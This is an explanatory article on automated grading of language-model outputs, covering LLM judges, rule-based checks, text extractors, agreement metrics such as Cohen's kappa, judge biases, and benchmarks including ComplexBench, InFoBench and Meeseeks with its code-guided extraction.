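# Code-guided, rule-augmented grading by language models: judge capability and reliability

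## How automated grading works and how its accuracy is measured

Automated grading uses software instead of people to judge the quality of a language model's output. The software can be an ordinary program, such as a word counter, or a second language model that reads the output and returns a verdict. Developers use automated grading to rank models on benchmarks, watch for failures in live products and produce training signals for new models. Human graders remain the standard for comparison, but there is far too much output for them to read. For example, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, tested 15 models on ComplexBench, which has 5,306 yes-or-no questions per model, for a total of almost 80,000 verdicts.

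A word counter can misgrade a reply if it counts text outside the requested content. *Ask, Fail, Repeat* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Meeseeks, a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, with the example of a user who asks for a 2,000-word report on language models. The reply opens with "Okay, I will write you a 2000-word essay", continues with a 1,998-word report, and closes with "I hope you like the answer." A counter run over the whole reply returns 2,012 because the opening and closing remarks add 14 words. If the user had set a maximum of 2,000 words, the reply would fail by that count, although the report itself is within the limit.

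Which text to count is partly a matter of convention. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, deliberately count all visible text, including headings and framing text. Their tasks ask for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, so an otherwise perfect answer that opens with a polite sentence fails under their rule but passes under the convention of Wang and colleagues.

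A language model can tell a greeting from a report, but it counts words badly. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, had four models check texts against word limits up to 90 times each, with the sampling temperature at 0, the setting meant to make outputs repeatable. The yes-or-no verdicts hardly ever changed, but the word counts that the models gave in their explanations did, for instance from 185 in one run to 192 in another. For a 200-word limit, the most common count appeared in only about 19% of runs on average. Shergadwala measured repeatability, not correctness, and the verdicts may well have been right, since both of those counts satisfy the limit. But a grader whose count varies by seven words is not much use when the limit is 190. Wen and colleagues measured correctness, and found that a 2023 version of GPT-4 agreed with people on 82% of questions that involve counting, compared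 with 95% when programs did the checking.

### Judges and programs

A language model that grades another model's output is a *judge*, and the model that produced the output is the *evaluated model*. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of this practice, represents the judge as a function, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where each C is a candidate output and the result R can be a score, a ranking or a selection.

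Three formats are common, and Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, set them out early on:

- **Scoring one output.** The judge sees a single answer and grades it. This is cheap, but scores can shift when someone swaps the judge model for another.
- **Comparing two outputs.** The judge picks the better answer or declares a tie. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models: 10 models make 45 pairs, 100 models make 4,950.
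- **Comparing with a reference answer.** The judge also receives a *reference answer*, that is, a known correct answer. Zheng and colleagues tried this on ten maths questions, each in two orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without the reference and in 3 of 20 with it.

A *requirement* is a single condition in the instruction, such as a length or a topic. Checking whether an output meets one belongs to the first format, with a yes or no instead of a score.

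*Rule checks* can take over some of these questions. They are fixed programs that decide a yes-or-no question about an output, for example by counting its words or searching it for a keyword. IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, uses only rule checks. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the AI developer Anthropic, says that grading by code is fast, cheap and reproducible, and that engineers can find out why it went wrong. Its main weakness is brittleness. In the guide's example, a task asks for a script without naming a file path, but the test looks for the script at one particular path, so a model that saves a good script elsewhere fails. Judges can handle such variation and open-ended questions, but they cost more, have some randomness, and need calibration against human graders.

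The terms "rule augmentation" and *rule-augmented evaluation* cause confusion because they describe different methods. Li and colleagues use "rule augmentation" to mean writing principles and scoring rubrics into the judge's prompt, with the judge still deciding everything. Wen and colleagues define *rule-augmented evaluation* as grading in which a rule check, rather than the judge, settles the countable questions.

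### What 90% accuracy can hide

To find out how good a grader is, researchers have people grade a sample of the same outputs and then compare verdicts. Here is an invented sample of 100 outputs, of which the human checkers find 90 right and 10 wrong:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right output | 88 | 2 (false fails) | 90 |
| Wrong output | 8 (false passes) | 2 | 10 |
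| Total | 96 | 4 | 100 |

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that match the human label, here 88 + 2 out of 100, or 90%. Many papers call this agreement or exact match, which are more cautious terms because human labels can be wrong too. A *false pass* is a wrong output that the judge grades as right, and a *false fail* is a right output that it grades as wrong.

*Precision* and *recall* each describe one kind of verdict, pass or fail. For fails, precision is the share of the judge's fail verdicts that were correct (2 of 4, or 50%), and recall is the share of wrong outputs that the judge caught (2 of 10, or 20%). For passes, the same judge has a precision of 92% (88 of 96) and a recall of 98% (88 of 90). Papers differ in which verdict they treat as "positive", so a paper that reports "98% recall" without naming the verdict could be describing this judge, which misses eight of the ten wrong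 outputs.

So the judge is 90% accurate but nearly useless for finding errors. A program that passed every output without reading it would also be 90% accurate. The judge also overstates the evaluated model's pass rate, giving 96% where people found 90%.

*Cohen's kappa* is the usual remedy. It asks how far two graders agree beyond what chance would give:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each grader passed and failed outputs at random, at their usual rates. In the table, people pass 90% of outputs and the judge passes 96%. By chance, they would both pass an output 0.90 × 0.96 = 86.4% of the time and both fail it 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.4% of the time, so pₑ is 0.868. Kappa is then (0.900 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868), or about 0.24. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1, and the program that passes everything gets exactly 0.

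Real judges can be much better at recognising valid outputs than invalid ones. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested judges on feedback about 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Even the strongest recognised over 96% of the valid outputs but under 25% of the invalid ones. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, Google warned in October 2026 that a lenient judge looks accurate when most items in a test set are valid, and advised teams to use measures that correct for chance.

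Kappa can be very low when one label is very common, even if the graders hardly ever differ. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), human experts agreed on 92.6% of labels but had a kappa of 0.067, because nearly every label was "correct". Shergadwala reports a check in which repeated verdicts agreed 99.8% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two sets of ratings, was 0.523. Both works use alternatives that stay high in such cases. *AI scientists* uses PABAK, which fixes chance agreement at one half for two labels and gives 0.853 for the experts. Shergadwala prefers Gwet's AC1, which gives 0.996.

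These alternatives are reasonable for measuring whether graders are consistent, but poor for measuring whether a judge catches errors. For the table above, PABAK is 0.80 and AC1 is about 0.89, which would make a judge that misses most errors look excellent. Balanced accuracy, the average of the recall on right outputs and the recall on wrong ones, reflects those misses better, at 59%. But even *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), which argues for that measure, advises readers to inspect the underlying counts. Those four counts, in the middle of the table, take little space to report, and every measure here can be calculated from them.

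It also helps to check that two figures were computed on the same items. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges with human preferences on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers, and report that 85% exact match corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it. They describe the labels as balanced between "A", "B" and "tie", which would make chance agreement one third and give a kappa near 0.78 for 85% exact match. Their exact-match figure excludes all comparisons that people called ties. If kappa includes them, as seems likely, they account for much of the gap.

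### When failures are rare

Precision matters most when a judge monitors a live product, where nearly all outputs are good. Suppose one output in 1,000 is bad, and a judge catches every bad one but also flags 2% of the good ones. In 1,000 outputs it raises about 21 flags, and only one is correct, so its precision is under 5% even though its accuracy is 98%.

Russell (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describes a worse case at MagicSchool, whose AI tools for schools handle millions of messages a month. Only 0.6% of the flags from its judges pointed to a real failure, and analysts spent much of their time on the false ones. The team loosened the rubrics, chose a judge model separately for each check, and ran the judge several times, raising a flag only if every run said fail. Precision rose to 49%, and all 21 judges still caught every case in a synthetic set of egregious failures. That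 test doesn't measure how many subtler failures the judges now miss in real traffic, where the stricter condition for raising a flag probably lowers recall somewhat.

### Known biases

Some errors of judges have a direction, and running the same judge again does not remove them:

- **Order bias** is a preference for an output because of its place in the prompt. Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge's rate of choosing answer A lay from one half when every pair appeared in both orders, and found anything from 0.2 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 19 (Qwen 3 8B).
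- **Length bias** is a preference for longer outputs regardless of content. Norman and colleagues found next to none, while Soumik, in *Judging the Judges*, found that Llama and Gemini judges favoured longer answers and Claude Sonnet 4 shorter ones.
- **Self-preference** is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs or its own style. Zheng and colleagues suspected it but had too little data to establish it; *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports it in judges that handle images as well as text.

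Soumik's largest effect was a plainer one, a preference for Markdown formatting over ordinary prose.

Qwen 3 8B also shows why consistency is weak evidence of quality. Its verdicts were almost perfectly stable across repeated runs, but a judge that always chose the first answer would be even more stable. The usual defence against this kind of position bias, proposed by Zheng and colleagues, is to ask twice with the order of the answers swapped and record a tie if the verdicts conflict.

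When a judge answers a yes-or-no question about a single output, order bias can't occur because there are no other outputs to order. The output's length and formatting can still bias the judge. A word-counting program doesn't have these biases, but it can make other errors, mainly by counting the wrong text.

### Extractor, rule check and judge

A reply containing a 2,000-word report may also include a greeting and a closing remark. Before a rule check can count the report's words, an *extractor* has to isolate the part of the output to which the question applies, in this case the report. The extractor can be a language model that retypes the relevant text or a short program that cuts it out.

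In the example request, the length and topic requirements are then graded differently. For length, the extractor should return the 1,998 words of the report, and a rule check counts them and applies whatever tolerance its designers chose. For topic, the judge reads the reply and answers whether it is about language models. In Meeseeks, a label on each requirement determines the grading method in advance. If the label names a rule, the matching program runs on the extracted text, and if the label is empty, the judge decides.

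Errors on the first route can be hard to spot. If the extractor leaves the greeting in, the rule check counts correctly but returns the wrong number, and neither the verdict nor a test of the counter alone would reveal the mistake. Measuring *end-to-end accuracy*, the share of the whole pipeline's final verdicts that human checkers confirm, would reveal it. If the extractor is right 95% of the time and the rule check is right 99% of the time, end-to-end accuracy is about 94%, assuming that their errors are independent and never cancel out.

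## Splitting an instruction into yes-or-no questions for rules and a judge model

A pipeline can check length with code and topic with a judge model only after someone has split the instruction into separate requirements. For *InFoBench*, Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) split 500 instructions by hand into 2,250 yes-or-no *scoring questions*, each testing one requirement. "Make a questionnaire to help hotel guests write hotel reviews" becomes three questions: is the text a questionnaire, is it meant for hotel guests, and would it help them write reviews? One expert wrote each set of questions and another checked it.

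Human graders agree more when they answer yes-or-no questions than when they give one overall score. Three experts graded five models' replies to 50 of the instructions, first with an overall score from 1 to 5 and then question by question. Qin and colleagues converted both sets of grades into comparisons between two replies (one is better, or they tie). The experts' agreement on these comparisons (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.28 with overall scores and 0.53 with question-by-question grading.

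InFoBench has a judge model, an early version of GPT-4, answer every question. On the 50 instructions, it matched the experts' majority verdict 89% of the time. Qin and colleagues examined its errors on questions where the experts mostly agreed. Some were counting errors, such as accepting a string of 17 characters as having exactly 20. Others involved a failed precondition. For example, one task asked for first date ideas for different budgets, with an estimated cost for each. The reply left out some of the estimates, but GPT-4 still judged that it covered different budget ranges. ComplexBench, which also uses scoring questions, addresses both kinds of error by using rule checks to count and making some questions depend on others.

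### ComplexBench's instructions

Wen and colleagues had 12 college students write ComplexBench's 1,150 instructions and 5,306 scoring questions, about 4.6 per instruction. The students wrote most of the instructions by making existing ones harder. The requirements cover keywords, format (length, bullet points, punctuation), meaning (topic, tone, sentiment) and general usefulness, which includes factual accuracy and whether the reply does the basic task at all.

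The benchmark is new mainly in how it combines requirements. In 475 instructions, all the requirements apply at once. Another 240 contain a *chain*, a series of tasks to do in order, such as writing song lyrics and then two comments on the song. A further 350 contain a *selection*, where a condition determines which of several tasks the model should do, and the remaining 85 contain both.

In a selection, a model can choose the correct branch by luck. When an instruction had two branches, the students had made the first one correct about 70% of the time, so a model that always took the first branch would have looked better than it was. Wen and colleagues wrote extra versions with changed conditions until the correct branch was equally likely to be in each position.

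### Two routes to a verdict

As in Meeseeks, each scoring question has a field for a rule. If the field contains one, for example a permitted length of 1 to 100 characters, the verdict takes two steps:

e = M_ext(I, q, o)

r_q = R_q(e)

Here, I is the instruction, q is the scoring question, and o is the evaluated model's output. M_ext is the extractor, a language model with an extraction prompt, and e is the part of the output it returns. R_q is the rule check for question q. The verdict r_q is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

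If the field is empty, the judge decides in one step:

r_q = M_eva(I, q, o)

M_eva is a language model with a grading prompt. It receives o, the whole output, even if the question concerns a single paragraph. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each task an outline and ties each requirement to one section, and both programs and judges grade only that section's text. This works because the outline fixes where each section goes. ComplexBench's outputs have no common layout, so a language model has to find the relevant text.

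The extractor must copy continuous passages of the output word for word. If a question applies to several passages, such as the dialogue in each shot of a film script, the extractor separates them with "||". It answers "All" if the question covers the whole output and "None" if the relevant text is missing. It explains its choice before it answers. It also gets six worked examples, drawn from one set for questions about a single passage and from another for questions about several.

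The extractor also has to ignore whether the text meets the requirement. Suppose a speech needs a title of at most 10 characters and the evaluated model wrote one of 14. If the extractor looked for a title that fit the limit, it might shorten the original, and the rule check would then pass a title the evaluated model never wrote.

In one sample from Wen and colleagues, the task is to give an example of continuous learning in at most 200 Chinese characters and then write an article against it. The extractor correctly copies the example and leaves out the article, but it also copies the heading "Example:", which adds a few characters to the count. The sample's rule also has a mistake, since it requires fewer than 200 characters and so fails a text of exactly 200. Because this extractor retypes the text, it can introduce errors even when it has found the right passage, which is one reason for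 later methods to have the extractor write a program instead.

Under the judge's prompt, an output passes only if it meets the requirement completely. The judge must answer no if the output is only "basically correct" or lacks whatever the question is about. The prompt also includes rules for specific cases. Words like "firstly" and "next" don't count as bullet points. Stray words from another language violate a requirement to write in one language, unless the instruction calls for several languages. If a question is about "every" or "all" items, a single exception makes the answer no.

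Wen and colleagues gave their human checkers nearly the same strict standard as the judge. Agreement between the checkers and the judge therefore measures how well the judge applies that standard. An ordinary user might be more forgiving than either.

The judge takes one question at a time and writes a short analysis before each answer. Wen and colleagues also tried presenting all of an instruction's questions together, and asking for only a yes or no, but both changes lowered agreement with people. The best format may depend on the judge. *IF-CRITIC* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with the same lead author, tested newer models with single questions and with the whole list, using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons at length before answering, did better with the whole list (an average F1 of 0.849, against 0.832 for single questions).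 GPT-4.1, which doesn't, did better with single questions (0.794 against 0.771). The format made almost no difference for Gemini 3 Pro.

### Questions that depend on other questions

Some requirements make sense only if the model has met another one first. If it picks the wrong branch of a selection, there is little point in giving it credit for the length of what it wrote there. Wen and colleagues therefore adjust each verdict after all the questions have been answered separately:

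r′_q = r_q ∧ (r_p for every p in Dep(q))

Dep(q) is the set of questions on which q depends, and ∧ means "and". The final verdict r′_q is yes only if q and every question in Dep(q) were answered yes. In a selection, the questions about a branch depend on whether the model chose that branch correctly. In a chain, the questions about a later task depend on the earlier task. For the song, the questions about the comments depend only on whether the model wrote any lyrics, so a model that forgets to put the lyrics in quotation marks fails one question, and the verdicts on the comments don't change.

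The formula uses the original verdicts r_p, not the adjusted ones. In a chain of three tasks, a failure in the first therefore affects the third only if the third task's questions list the first task, or if the second task also fails by its own original verdict.

In one conditional instruction from the dataset, for example, the model has to decide whether each of two countries has Special Drawing Rights, a reserve asset of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). If a country has them, the model should write an application to withdraw funds, in bullet points and at least 300 characters long. If it doesn't, the model should explain why in at most 100 characters. Country A is a developing IMF member that has just suffered a natural disaster, and Country B is a rich member with ample reserves. According to the scoring questions, A has the rights and B does not.

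Imagine a reply that gets Country A right but writes an application of only 280 characters. It treats Country B as having the rights too, and adds a sensible 90-character note that B has no need to use them. The verdicts might be:

| Scoring question | Decided by | Depends on | Verdict on its own | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finds that A has the rights | Judge | – | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Finds that B does not | Judge | – | 0 | 0 |
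| 3. Writes an application for A | Judge | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Application is sound and accurate | Judge | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Application has at least 300 characters | Rule | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6. Application uses bullet points | Judge | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7. Explains why B lacks the rights | Judge | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Explanation is sound and accurate | Judge | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 9. Explanation has at most 100 characters | Rule | 2 | 1 | 0 |
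| **Total** | | | **6 of 9** | **4 of 9** |

The note about Country B doesn't explain what the instruction asked it to explain, so it earns no points when the questions have dependencies. Without dependencies, it would earn two points for being sensible and short.

But dependencies also make a bad question do more damage, and question 2 looks like one. The IMF allocates Special Drawing Rights to its member countries, including rich ones, so the imagined reply is arguably right about Country B. The reply still loses four of the nine points for that answer, two of them only because of dependencies. A better judge or better rule checks would not fix this. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) makes a similar criticism of ComplexBench in general, that its grades can be no better than its scoring questions, which sometimes fix one interpretation of an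 instruction that allows several.

### From verdicts to a score

The final score is the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio (DRFR), which Qin and colleagues introduced with InFoBench. It is the number of questions that the evaluated model passed, divided by the number of questions:

DRFR = Σ r′_ij / Σ m_i

Here r′_ij is the final verdict on question j of instruction i, and m_i is the number of questions for that instruction. InFoBench has no dependencies, so it uses the unadjusted verdicts.

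The reply above scores 4/9, or 44%. If the same model passes all three questions of a second instruction, its ratio over both is 7/12, or 58%. Averaging the two instructions' separate ratios would give 72%, because DRFR pools the questions and so gives more weight to instructions that have more of them. DRFR also weights every question equally, so a missing bullet point lowers the score as much as a false statement. *TOWER* (2024) instead weights InFoBench's questions by their place in a tree of the instruction's requirements.

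GPT-4-1106, from November 2023, scored 0.800 on ComplexBench, the highest of the 15 models. Wen and colleagues say it failed 20% of the instructions, but the score is the share of questions it passed. With four or five questions per instruction, GPT-4 probably failed at least one question on much more than 20% of the instructions.

Small differences in these scores mean little. Zhou and Shbita report that a model's score can shift by up to 2% when the same judge regrades the same outputs with different random seeds. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.788 and GLM-4 scored 0.779, so regrading might change the order of the top three.

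Zhou and Shbita also found differences of 2–4% between the Chinese and English versions. Length limits could account for some of that. In Chinese, 100 characters make a short paragraph, but the English version of the Special Drawing Rights task also allows 100 characters, which is fewer than 20 words. *When Thinking Fails* (2025), which uses ComplexBench to study how reasoning affects instruction-following, translated all the scoring rules into English and checked them by hand.

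### How much the rules add

To test the method, Wen and colleagues sampled 200 instructions and had people grade replies from five evaluated models, one scoring question at a time. GPT-4-1106 was the judge. They compared the full method with the judge alone and with *direct scoring*, in which the judge gives the whole reply a mark from 1 to 10 and anything above 5 counts as a yes to all its questions. The table gives each method's agreement with people:

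| Questions | Rules and judge | Judge alone | Direct scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-defined (17% of questions) | 95.36% | 82.02% | 62.02% |
| Open-ended (83%) | 86.28% | 86.28% | 77.83% |
| All | 87.82% | 85.56% | 75.18% |

Direct scoring is a weak baseline because it can't pass a reply on one requirement and fail it on another. Comparing the first two columns is more informative. On rule-defined questions, rules eliminate about three quarters of the judge's disagreements with people. On open-ended questions, the two methods are the same because the judge decides in both.

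The overall gain is only 2.3 points, because it depends on how many questions the rules apply to:

overall gain = share of rule-defined questions × gain on those questions = 0.17 × (95.36 − 82.02) ≈ 2.3 points

Better rules couldn't raise agreement much further. If extraction and rule checks matched people on every rule-defined question, overall agreement would be 0.17 × 100 + 0.83 × 86.28, or about 88.6%, which is 0.8 points above the actual result. Raising the judge's agreement on open-ended questions by one point would add slightly more.

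In the experiment, rules remove most of the disagreements on the questions they cover, but these are a small share of all disagreements on ComplexBench. About 94% of the remaining disagreements are on open-ended questions. Rules would help more on a benchmark with more countable requirements. If half the questions were rule-defined and the accuracies stayed the same, rules would add 6.7 points.

The gain also shrinks as judges get better at the countable questions. Wen and colleagues' *IF-CRITIC* tests judges on Multi-IF, a set of requirements labelled by checking programs. Without help from rules, Qwen 2.5 72B had an F1 of 0.90 on requirements that the output met and 0.59 on those that it violated. For o4-mini the figures were 0.96 and 0.89. On three other sets, which have human labels and a wider range of requirements, o4-mini's F1 on violations was between 0.60 and 0.76. Human labels are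 noisier than a program's, and this probably explains some of the difference, but judges seem to have improved faster at counting than at the rest of the job.

Rules may matter more when the verdicts are used to train another model. To create training data for IF-CRITIC, a small specialised judge, Wen and colleagues had one model extract the text for each length requirement, measured it with a script, and had another model revise its critique based on the result. When they left out each filtering step in turn, removing the rule-based one lowered average F1 by between 3 and 7 points, the largest drop from any single step on three of the four test sets.

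Even a perfect judge would sometimes disagree with the human labels on open-ended questions, because experts disagree with each other. When Qin and colleagues had three experts answer the same scoring questions about five replies, one expert disagreed with the other two on at least two of the replies for about 30–40% of the questions. Many of those questions depended on words like "appealing", or on whether a letter was "around" 250 words long.

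The 88% agreement with people should also be compared with what a judge would get by answering yes to every question. The 15 models' scores on ComplexBench run from 55% to 80%, so such a judge would probably agree with people about that often. Direct scoring, at 75%, may be hardly better than always answering yes.

### Why agreement on whole replies is lower

Wen and colleagues also had people compare two replies to the same instruction and choose the better one or declare a tie. They converted the automatic scores into the same three options. Over 500 pairs, the full method agreed with people on 61.4%, compared with 57.4% without dependencies and 51.2% for direct scoring. Dependencies therefore produced a net gain of 20 pairs. This gain is modest, but larger in percentage points than the gain from rules on single questions. It is also plausible, because people are unlikely to credit a reply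 for good formatting if it answers the wrong branch of the instruction.

The method agrees with humans on 88% of questions but only 61% of pairs. This is partly because pairs have three options instead of two, so matches by chance are rarer. Errors also accumulate over the roughly nine verdicts that each pair involves. If each verdict has an 88% chance of matching the human one, independently of the others, all nine match only about 30% of the time. Agreement on pairs can still be well above 30% because many errors don't change which reply wins.

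Ties are especially easy to misjudge, because if two replies each meet four of five requirements, a single wrong verdict makes one of them the winner. In InFoBench, the human comparisons come from the experts' answers to the same scoring questions, so people and judge grade by the same criteria. GPT-4 answered 89% of the questions correctly but got only 59% of the comparisons right. In another 38% it confused a tie with a win, and in 3% it preferred the wrong reply. Accuracy was lower when instructions had more questions, as one would expect if errors accumulate. GPT-4 got 66% of comparisons right in the easy set, which averages 2.7 questions per instruction, and 52% in the hard set, which averages 6.3.

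ComplexBench's annotators judged which reply both followed the instruction better and was of higher quality, without adding up scoring questions, so their judgments could differ from DRFR's. They could treat a factual error as worse than two missing bullet points, while DRFR would favour the reply with the error. They could also call two very poor replies a tie even if one met one more requirement than the other.

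*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these disputes by keeping only clear cases. It uses a pair only if one reply does at least as well as the other on every requirement and better on at least one, and if two annotators agree that the preference is right. Ranking is still hard even for Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge tested, which reached a Kendall correlation of 0.609 with the correct order, compared with 0.755 for people. (Kendall's scale runs from −1 to 1, so this 0.609 isn't comparable with the 61.4% above. Without ties, it would mean that about 80% of pairs were in the right order.) Gemini was again worse at finding faults, with an F1 of 0.91 on requirements that a reply met but 0.68 on those that it violated. In these pairs the worse reply differs only by its extra violations, so a judge that misses them will rate the two replies as equal.

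## Letting the model write code to extract the text being graded

When a user asks for 150 sentences, an extractor that retypes text has to write all 150 again before a rule check can count them. If it drops one, the check fails a correct reply, and if it invents one, the check passes a reply with only 149.

Even a low error rate per item adds up over such a long list. If errors are independent, an extractor that copies each sentence correctly 99% of the time would get all 150 right only about 22% of the time. At 99.9% per sentence, that rises to 86%. In trials with GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B, Wang and colleagues found that extraction became much less accurate as lists grew, mainly because the models made things up, though their 2025 preprint gives no figures for the decline. In June 2026, Reyhan, Bajor and Hao (2026), in *LongArray-Extract*, still called the extraction of long lists a difficult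 problem in production. Their employer sells document-processing software, so it has some commercial interest in that claim.

Retyping also takes a lot of computation, because the extractor has to write out all 2,000 words of an essay just to remove a greeting. Meeseeks repeats this work for every attempt it grades, and by default the evaluated model gets up to three attempts at each prompt.

Wang and colleagues at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, have the extractor model write a short function instead. The model still reads the whole reply, but the function cuts out the relevant part. Ordinary software then runs the function on the original reply and passes the result to the rule checks.

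### A 98-token function for a 2,754-token report

The preprint illustrates this with a reply that contains a report on spam. The reply opens by explaining that what follows is a simplified outline, continues with the report, which is over 2,000 words long, and closes with a note that repeats the explanation. A ComplexBench-style extractor retypes the report, which takes 2,754 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The Meeseeks extractor writes a function of 98 tokens, built around one regular expression, a pattern that describes which text to match:

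```
^.*# Research Report: |.---Please note that.*$
```

The vertical bar separates two alternatives. The first matches everything from the start of the reply (`^`) through the words "# Research Report: ". The second matches everything from the dashes before the closing note to the end of the reply (`$`). In both, `.*` stands for any amount of text, and the DOTALL setting lets it run across line breaks. Python's `re.sub` function replaces each match with nothing, which leaves the report.

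The model writes a comment before the pattern, stating which text to keep and which phrases mark its boundaries. The comment gives the model a chance to reason first, much like the explanation that ComplexBench's extractor writes before its answer.

In this example, writing the function takes 28 times fewer output tokens than retyping the text. The extractor still has to read the whole reply, so the number of input tokens doesn't fall. The saving grows with the length of the text. A function that removes the greeting from a 5,000-word report would be about as long as this one, but retyping the report would take more than twice as many tokens as retyping the text here. For a ten-character title, retyping takes fewer tokens than writing any function.

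Wang and colleagues mention another speed-up, this one from processing 200 replies at once instead of one at a time. Their pipeline can now grade the whole dataset in 10 to 15 minutes, four to five times faster than before.

An extraction function that only deletes text can't misspell a word or add a sentence, because it works on the original characters. It can still keep too much or too little. But a model can also write a function that returns sentences the model has typed out itself, and that function would have all the problems of retyping.

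Functions work best when the layout of a reply shows where the relevant text is. Code can find headings, numbers, line breaks and fixed phrases, but it can't easily select text by meaning. Another example in the preprint asks for 32 informal comments and 40 formal ones. A short function can separate the two groups if the reply puts each under its own heading. If the reply mixes them without labels, the extractor has to identify the informal comments by reading them, then write that selection into the code. It could retype those comments inside the function or list their line numbers, which would require counting lines accurately.

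### Grading 80 comments step by step

The preprint also prints a complete entry from the dataset. The prompt asks for 80 colloquial comments, written from a consumer's perspective, for the comment section of short videos about Meituan's takeaway coupons. Each comment must be 10 characters long, counting only Chinese characters, and none may repeat. The entry has four scoring questions:

| Scoring question | Text to extract | Rule label | Depends on |
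|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Are these comments about the coupons? | – | – | – |
| 1. Are there 80 colloquial comments? | Comments | item_count:[80,80] | 0 |
| 2. Are all comments 10 characters long? | Comments | each_length:[10,10] | 0 |
| 3. Are the comments free of repeats? | Comments | non_repeat | 0 |

The judge decides question 0. The other three questions go to rule checks, which need the comments as a list.

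The dataset supplies a prompt for extracting the text being graded. The preprint's sample prompt, from a different task, tells the extractor to return all the lyrics in a reply as a Python list, with each lyric as a separate item. A rule check can count items only if the extractor has separated them. The sample prompt specifies the text to find but doesn't mention any requirement on it, so the extractor is less likely to adjust the text to fit a limit. Because questions 1 to 3 all concern the same text, they can share one extraction, whereas ComplexBench's extractor works on one question at a time.

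A *coding flag* in the data determines which model extracts the text. If the flag is present, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model trained for programming, writes a function to extract the text. Otherwise, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct retypes it. The printed entry omits its flag, but Wang and colleagues designed the coding route for text like a list of 80 items. Because the flag belongs to the prompt's data, it can reflect how long the text is likely to be, but not how a particular reply is laid out.

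Suppose the evaluated model writes a greeting and then 80 numbered lines. A function for this reply could be very short (this one is an illustration, not taken from Meeseeks):

```python
def extract(reply):
    return re.findall(r'^\d+\. (.+)$', reply, flags=re.MULTILINE)
```

The function finds every line that begins with a number, a full stop and a space, and returns the rest of the line. The greeting has no number, so the function leaves it out. If the coding extractor fails, the general extractor takes over and retypes the comments.

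The rule checks then run on the list. The label item_count:[80,80] sets the minimum and maximum number of items to 80, each_length:[10,10] sets the minimum and maximum length of each item to 10, and non_repeat checks for duplicates. Question 1 uses the word "colloquial", but none of these labels tests for that, so 80 very formal comments could pass these checks.

The dependencies between questions come last. If the judge answers no to question 0, the other three questions fail automatically. Questions 2 and 3 don't depend on question 1, so a reply with only 79 comments can still pass on length and repetition.

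Meeseeks turns the verdicts into two scores. If the reply has 80 different comments about the coupons but one is only nine characters long, it passes three of the four questions. The *utility rate*, the share of responses that satisfy every requirement of their prompt, counts the reply as a failure. The Meeseeks Score is an average over capability tags, which are labels for the skills that each requirement tests. The length question has two tags, one for very short texts and one for exact lengths, while the other questions have one each. The reply therefore scores 3 out of 5, or 60%, even though it passes 75% of the questions. An extraction error that made the length check fail would lower the score by the same amount.

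### How to read the 98.4% figure

Wang and colleagues report that code-guided extraction raised end-to-end accuracy from 78.7% to 98.4%, which cut the error rate by a factor of about 13. They claim this only for their own dataset. Three annotators with undergraduate degrees checked the results.

The preprint doesn't report how many verdicts the annotators checked. If they checked 125, then 98.4% means 123 were correct, with a 95% confidence interval of about 94% to 99.6%. With 2,500 verdicts, the interval would be 97.8% to 98.8%. Either way, the improvement over 78.7% is too large to be chance, but with the smaller sample the pipeline could be getting one verdict in 60 wrong or one in 20. The preprint also doesn't report how often the annotators disagreed, or whether they saw the pipeline's verdict before giving their own, which may have inclined them to accept it.

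The unit of scoring is missing too, and it makes a large difference. The annotators may have checked each scoring question separately, or they may have counted a reply as correct only if all its verdicts were right. With four questions per reply and independent errors, the two readings compare as follows:

| If the figures refer to | Accuracy per question | Replies with all four verdicts right |
|---|---|---|
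| Single questions | 78.7% → 98.4% | 38% → 94% |
| Whole replies | 94% → 99.6% | 78.7% → 98.4% |

On the first reading, the older method was very bad. In the preprint, the evaluated models' first-attempt Meeseeks Scores range from 65% to 83%, so a grader that passed everything would agree with people roughly that often. The retyping pipeline, at 78.7%, would hardly improve on that.

The preprint's tag counts also support this. About 61% of the 3,550 tags are for length, number of items, repetition, keywords or word frequency, all of which a program can check. If 61% of the questions went to rule checks and the judge's accuracy on the rest stayed the same, an overall gain of 19.7 points would require a gain of about 32 points on the rule-checked questions. The retyping method could then have been right on at most 68% of them, whereas ComplexBench's rules and retyping extractor were right on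 95% of its own countable questions.

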